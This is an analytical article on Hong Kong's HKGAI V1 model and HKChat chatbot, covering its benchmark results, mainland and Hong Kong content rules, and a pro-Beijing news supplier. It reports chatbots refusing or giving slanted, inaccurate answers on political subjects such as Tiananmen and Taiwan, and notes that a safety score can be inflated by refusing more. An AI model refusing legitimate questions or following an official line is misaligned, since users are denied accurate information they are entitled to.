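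The retrieved documents could also cause such omissions. HKChat added a news section in July 2026 based on reports from Dot Dot News, a pro-Beijing outlet in Hong Kong, but it isn't clear whether the chatbot also draws on those reports when it answers political questions.

HKGAI is also inconsistent about refusals. Han and colleagues list "refusal of sensitive questions" among the abilities they want to evaluate, measured by the rejection rate, but then praise V1 for addressing such questions directly. A developer could reasonably want a model to refuse to help with a crime but answer a question about a protest. However, Han and colleagues don't explain which questions V1 should refuse, so a refusal rate of zero could be a success or a failure by their own standard.

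### Other tests of values

HKGAI compared V1 with DeepSeek-R1 instead of V3 on two further benchmarks. On Flames, V1 scored 68.06 and R1 scored 30.12. On Beaver-zh-hk, which tests safety in Hong Kong's social and legal setting, V1 scored 88.95 and R1 scored 70.41.

Han and colleagues credit V1's search system for its 38-point lead on Flames, writing that the tasks require real-time retrieval. But the paper they cite for the benchmark is called *Flames: Benchmarking Value Alignment of LLMs in Chinese*, and it isn't obvious why a test of values would require the latest documents. Either they have misdescribed the test, or V1 had help from a search system that R1 may have lacked. If it had that help, the lead doesn't measure how much retraining changed the model's values.

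Beaver-zh-hk has 2,508 samples covering 29 scenarios, 14 for general risks and 15 for hazards specific to the region. Han and colleagues don't list the 15, so it is unclear how many are political. They scored the answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is an awkward choice because their human graders found most of ChatGPT's answers about Hong Kong unsafe. GPT-4o might still apply a written standard well even if its own answers would fail it, but they don't report checking its scores against human judgments. A model can also raise its harmlessness score by refusing more often, so V1's lead on this test doesn't show that it answers more frankly than R1.

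V1's scores on NaVAB, a benchmark of national values that HKGAI counts as one of its own, can differ greatly with the form of the question. When V1 had to choose among given answers, it scored above 0.92 for every country. On the part that Han and colleagues associate with free-form answers, it scored only 0.514 for China and 0.509 for the United Kingdom. Chatbot users mostly ask open questions, so the lower scores are more relevant to them. The developers also discuss the United States, France and Germany, but they give no separate result for Hong Kong.

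### No independent test of V1

Nobody outside HKGAI appears to have published a test of how V1 or HKChat answers questions, in English or Chinese, about the Tiananmen crackdown, the 2019 protests, Taiwan, Hong Kong's leaders or Jimmy Lai, the founder of the closed pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily. This is surprising, because HKChat has been free to download since November 2025 and a reporter could try a dozen such questions in an afternoon.

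Tests of other chatbots are easy to mistake for tests of HKGAI's. ABC News reported in July 2024 that SenseChat, an app for Hong Kong users from the Chinese company SenseTime, could not answer politically sensitive questions, including one about the Tiananmen crackdown. V1 did not exist yet. The Doubao video that Annie Lab checked was also mistaken for a test of HKGAI's chatbot. The answers that Hong Kong Free Press collected came from DeepSeek's own app, about a month before HKGAI launched V1.

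HKChat was built on V1 when it launched, according to The Star, but it now most likely uses HKGAI-V3. The best opportunity to test V1 on subjects such as Tiananmen has therefore probably passed.

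## Does it bring mainland-style content controls into Hong Kong?

On the mainland, a company must satisfy regulators about its chatbot's political answers before releasing it to the public. No Hong Kong law requires this. The dispute is over whether HKChat gives mainland-style answers anyway, refusing to discuss some subjects and repeating the official line on others.

### What the mainland requires

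Mainland China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and, according to a summary by Reporters Without Borders, must not produce content that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image. The ban on harming the country's image can apply even to a true account of a government's failure. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs this system.

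A technical standard sets numerical requirements for these duties. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a provider that wants to register has to take it seriously. It largely carries over TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also keeps at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. In a sample of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

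The limit on refusals covers some questions about China's political system, history and national image, so a model can't pass by staying silent about politics and has to give acceptable answers. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen to compare "Chinese-style democracy" with Western systems, none refused, and all three praised the Chinese system as superior. A low refusal rate like V1's therefore doesn't rule out mainland-style control.

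### Hong Kong has no AI law, but it has speech offenses

A mainland law applies in Hong Kong only if Beijing adds it to Annex III of the Basic Law, the city's constitutional document. Beijing has not added its rules on generative AI, and Hong Kong has no AI statute of its own. The Digital Policy Office issued a voluntary guideline in April 2025. It recommends that providers disclose AI-generated content through labels, watermarks or metadata, according to State Media Monitor's *Hong Kong Ta Kung Wen Wei Media Group* (2026). Han and colleagues write that HKGAI published the guideline with the government's support. Few other bodies in the city had the expertise, but HKGAI's role means the guideline is not an outside check on V1.

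Two developments in 2026 could change this. On 12 April, Sun Dong's bureau signed a memorandum with the CAC on artificial intelligence, cross-boundary data flows and blockchain. The government's announcement, *CE meets national cyberspace official* (2026), promises closer cooperation on cybersecurity and doesn't mention content rules. Hong Kong now has a formal channel to the agency that registers mainland chatbots, but there is no evidence that it has been used to pass on content rules. In July, the government said it was conducting an interdepartmental review of whether AI needed its own legislation, according to State Media Monitor.

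The city's security laws matter more at present. Beijing imposed the National Security Law in 2020 by adding it to Annex III. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life imprisonment. It also bans incitement to secession or subversion, and requires the Hong Kong government to strengthen supervision of the media and the internet. Hong Kong's own Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, passed in March 2024, raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if the offender worked with an external force. Sedition includes publishing material with the intention of stirring up hatred or contempt toward the country's fundamental system or the Hong Kong government. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent to cause violence. Criticism meant to improve the system is exempt.

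Neither law mentions chatbots, and no court appears to have decided who is responsible when a chatbot gives a seditious answer. A model has no intentions in the legal sense, but a developer who knew about such answers and left the service running would have reason to worry about being held responsible. So HKGAI would have a motive to be cautious even if the mainland had no AI rules.

### What came with DeepSeek

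HKGAI built its model on DeepSeek, whose maker must comply with the mainland's rules. In a PNAS Nexus study reported by Euronews (2026), researchers asked Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and models from elsewhere more than 100 questions about state politics. The Chinese models were more likely to refuse or to answer inaccurately, for instance on Taiwan's status, ethnic minorities and well-known democracy activists. A model built on DeepSeek inherits these tendencies unless its developer trains them out.

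SenseTime's SenseChat shows that mainland-style content controls can reach Hong Kong without a local law requiring them. ABC News reported that when the Associated Press tested SenseChat in July 2024, two months after its launch in the city, the app could not explain the 2019 protests or the Tiananmen crackdown. The report was mainly about HKGAI's first document assistant, but SenseChat is only a limited guide to how HKGAI's products would behave. SenseTime also does business on the mainland and may have found it simplest to use the same restrictions in both places, whereas HKGAI was building for Hong Kong.

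In HKGAI's own test, V1 refused 13% of sensitive questions, against 56% for DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that retraining reduced the refusals V1 would otherwise have inherited from DeepSeek. It is weaker evidence that V1 avoids slanted replies, because HKGAI's test apparently counted those as successes. The PNAS Nexus study treated inaccurate answers as possible censorship too, which is a better way to look for the kind of control that the mainland standard encourages.

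Retraining may also have affected some subjects more than others. The annotators worked on questions about Hong Kong, so their corrections probably changed what V1 writes about the city's courts more than what it writes about Xinjiang, though they could carry over to other subjects.

### "Compliant with PRC and HK laws"

HKGAI's graders could rate an answer safe only if it complied with the laws of both the People's Republic of China and Hong Kong. One defense of this requirement is that a publicly funded laboratory can't release a product that breaks the law, and some Chinese national laws, including the National Security Law, apply in Hong Kong.

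That defense works if "PRC laws" means the national laws that apply in Hong Kong. If it means mainland law in general, the graders were applying rules that HKGAI had no duty to follow, possibly including those on socialist values and the country's image. Han and colleagues don't say which they meant. Under the broader reading, a grading instruction that no legislature had debated would have come close to importing the mainland's standard outright.

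The developers also wanted answers to match "Hong Kong's mainstream social values", giving law, fairness and diversity as examples. Someone has to decide which values are mainstream, and the developers admit that their annotators may not represent the whole city. Recruiting more annotators might not solve this, because they too would be subject to the security laws and may hesitate to write a frank correction about a banned slogan or a jailed politician.

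Opinion polls could provide a check, but they have become harder to run. In February 2025 the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute suspended all its self-funded research after the authorities detained its president, Robert Chung, to investigate him under national security legislation, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *The Six-Monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2025).

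As a remedy, Han and colleagues planned to give V1's successor a written "constitution" based on the Basic Law, legal precedent and social norms, along with an independent oversight board of diverse local stakeholders. V1's own training followed internal guidelines. If HKGAI published the constitution, anyone could check whether it went further than Hong Kong law requires, but HKGAI does not appear to have published one or named a board.

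### Who supplies the news

Reports from Dot Dot News fill HKChat's news section. Dot Dot News belongs to the Hong Kong Ta Kung Wen Wei Media Group, which also publishes the newspapers Ta Kung Pao and Wen Wei Po and calls itself patriotic.

Beijing's Liaison Office, the central government's representative body in the city, used to control both newspapers. It held about 99.9% of Ta Kung Pao and 88.4% of Wen Wei Po through the company Guangdong Xin Wenhua, according to State Media Monitor. In 2021 that company transferred its majority holdings to the group. Lingua Sinica, a research site on Chinese-language media, describes the group as state-owned and under the Liaison Office's leadership. State Media Monitor also says the state directs the group's editorial line, citing former staff who described instructions passed down through management, but it has not obtained a current registry record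 showing who ultimately controls the group. Ching Cheong, a former deputy editor of Wen Wei Po, said in Hong Kong Free Press (2021) that when Beijing wants to publicize something, it uses "their tools, the Wen Wei Po and Ta Kung Pao".

People surely want local news in a local app, but that is a reason to have a news section, not to fill it from one publisher. The choice may be practical, since a large group can supply a steady stream of articles and a small newsroom may not have staff to spare for such a project. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office reports that at least six independent outlets, including Hong Kong Free Press and InMedia, faced tax audits at the same time in 2025. The tax authority called the audits routine. Hong Kong Free Press said they had diverted money and staff from journalism.

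HKGAI's relationship with the group goes beyond the news section. On 29 April 2026 the group announced an agreement for HKGAI to help it build a question-and-answer assistant based on its news archive and, later, a language model for media. State Media Monitor reports that the two will jointly write content review rules requiring anything the software generates to fit how "one country, two systems" works in practice and to match the city's mainstream values. It has not found an equivalent statement elsewhere in its global dataset.

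This is the clearest evidence that HKGAI has agreed to a political test for what a model may produce. Unlike the mainland's test, it refers to Hong Kong's constitutional arrangement rather than to socialist values, but an accurate news report could fail it. The agreement covers the group's own products, and it is not known whether HKGAI applies the same rules to HKChat.

### Supporters and missing critics

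Sun Dong said at the launch of V1 that combining DeepSeek's model with HKGAI's work exemplified "one country, two systems", as Liu reported in The Standard. On this view, the mainland provides the technology and Hong Kong adapts it, which is close to how the city's leaders generally describe Hong Kong's role.

Guo Yike presents the work as local adaptation. He compares pretraining a model to raising a child, who must learn local regulations and social values to understand "boundaries and context", according to China Daily (2026). He is open that restrictions are part of the product: "What truly makes a difference is localization and security compliance." In the press release carried by Finet, he says he wants V3 to be the model that best understands how Hong Kong's "government and enterprise think and operate". That is a sensible aim for office software, but a public chatbot also has to serve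 people who disagree with the government.

Some people outside the project accept that a local model will have political limits. Francis Fong, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the Associated Press in 2024 that it would "make sense" if the finished product appeared "politically correct", according to ABC News.

No lawmaker, academic or journalists' group in Hong Kong appears to have publicly accused HKGAI of importing mainland controls. Legislator Johnny Ng's questions to the government were about results and savings. Since 2021 the authorities have vetted everyone who stands for the legislature, so the lack of objections from lawmakers is weak evidence that the public is content.

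Fear may explain part of the silence elsewhere. In a Foreign Correspondents' Club survey cited by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 65% of respondents said they had censored themselves in the previous 18 months, and about 64% found their sources less willing to be quoted or to discuss sensitive subjects. Only 69 of 334 members replied, and worried journalists may have been more likely to reply. Nobody has shown that fear is why people don't criticize HKChat in particular. Hongkongers complained freely about wasted public money when they thought a video showed the chatbot speaking bad Cantonese. Many may use it for everyday tasks such as checking bus times and never ask about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

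### Is self-censorship any different in effect?

Someone who asks HKChat about the 2019 protests and gets a vague answer can't tell whether the vagueness comes from DeepSeek's training, a Hong Kong lawyer's advice or an engineer's caution, and the cause makes little difference to them at that moment.

The two systems still differ. A mainland provider has to pass a political test before launch, whereas a Hong Kong developer must judge the risk of being punished afterward. Hong Kong's courts also sometimes rule against the authorities in security cases. In March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal overturned the convictions of three people who had refused to comply with police demands for information. They were former members of the Hong Kong Alliance, which used to organize the city's Tiananmen vigil. A Hongkonger who gets a poor answer can also open Gemini or a foreign newspaper, which a person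 on the mainland can't easily do.

However, legal uncertainty might lead a careful Hong Kong developer to avoid more than the law forbids. The mainland gives developers numerical targets and penalizes them for refusing too much, whereas Hong Kong has broadly worded offenses and no list of safe questions. The conviction of two former Stand News editors for sedition in August 2024, the first such case against the media since the 1997 handover, makes such caution understandable.

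On balance, Hong Kong's version does less damage as long as people can look for information elsewhere. This protection is weaker where an institution chooses the tool for its users. Han and colleagues want to develop teaching tools for the local curriculum, and a pupil who uses one in class may not think to compare its account of 1989 with another.

### Selling localized models in Southeast Asia

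At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, HKGAI announced that it would take its models overseas. Guo told Xie that the center was working with mainland companies on a service for ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and wanted to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. He called Hong Kong a good testing ground for adapting models to local rules and values. When V1 launched, Sun had hoped to serve tens of millions of overseas Chinese, so the intended market has grown.

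Such models are needed. Chuor (2026), a researcher at the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, notes in *Local languages and cultural data are essential for inclusive AI* that leading models remain weak in Khmer. But buyers have alternatives. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION covers 11 Southeast Asian languages, and the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat is building Sahabat AI, according to Fortune (2026).

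In principle, buyers could set their own values. HKGAI's method works with any group of annotators, so Cambodians could correct answers in Khmer and HKGAI could train a Cambodian version on the corrections. How much control buyers would have depends on whether they get the model's weights or only access to it. Guo's name for the service translates roughly as "tokens going overseas", which suggests that customers may pay to use a model on someone else's servers, where the operator could change the model or its filters without asking them. A buyer that received the weights could inspect, retrain and keep the model. HKGAI has not made clear which it is offering.

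The buyer may also be a government whose values differ from those of its citizens. ASEAN includes one-party states as well as democracies, and HKGAI's method would work for either.

Even a well-intentioned buyer could miss what the model has inherited from DeepSeek. Cambodian annotators would probably concentrate on Cambodia and might never check its answers about China. This would matter a great deal to the Philippines or Vietnam, which dispute Beijing's claims in the South China Sea, because Reporters Without Borders found that DeepSeek follows the official Chinese line on territorial claims. Before signing a contract, their officials should ask any model on offer, in their own languages, who owns the disputed islands.
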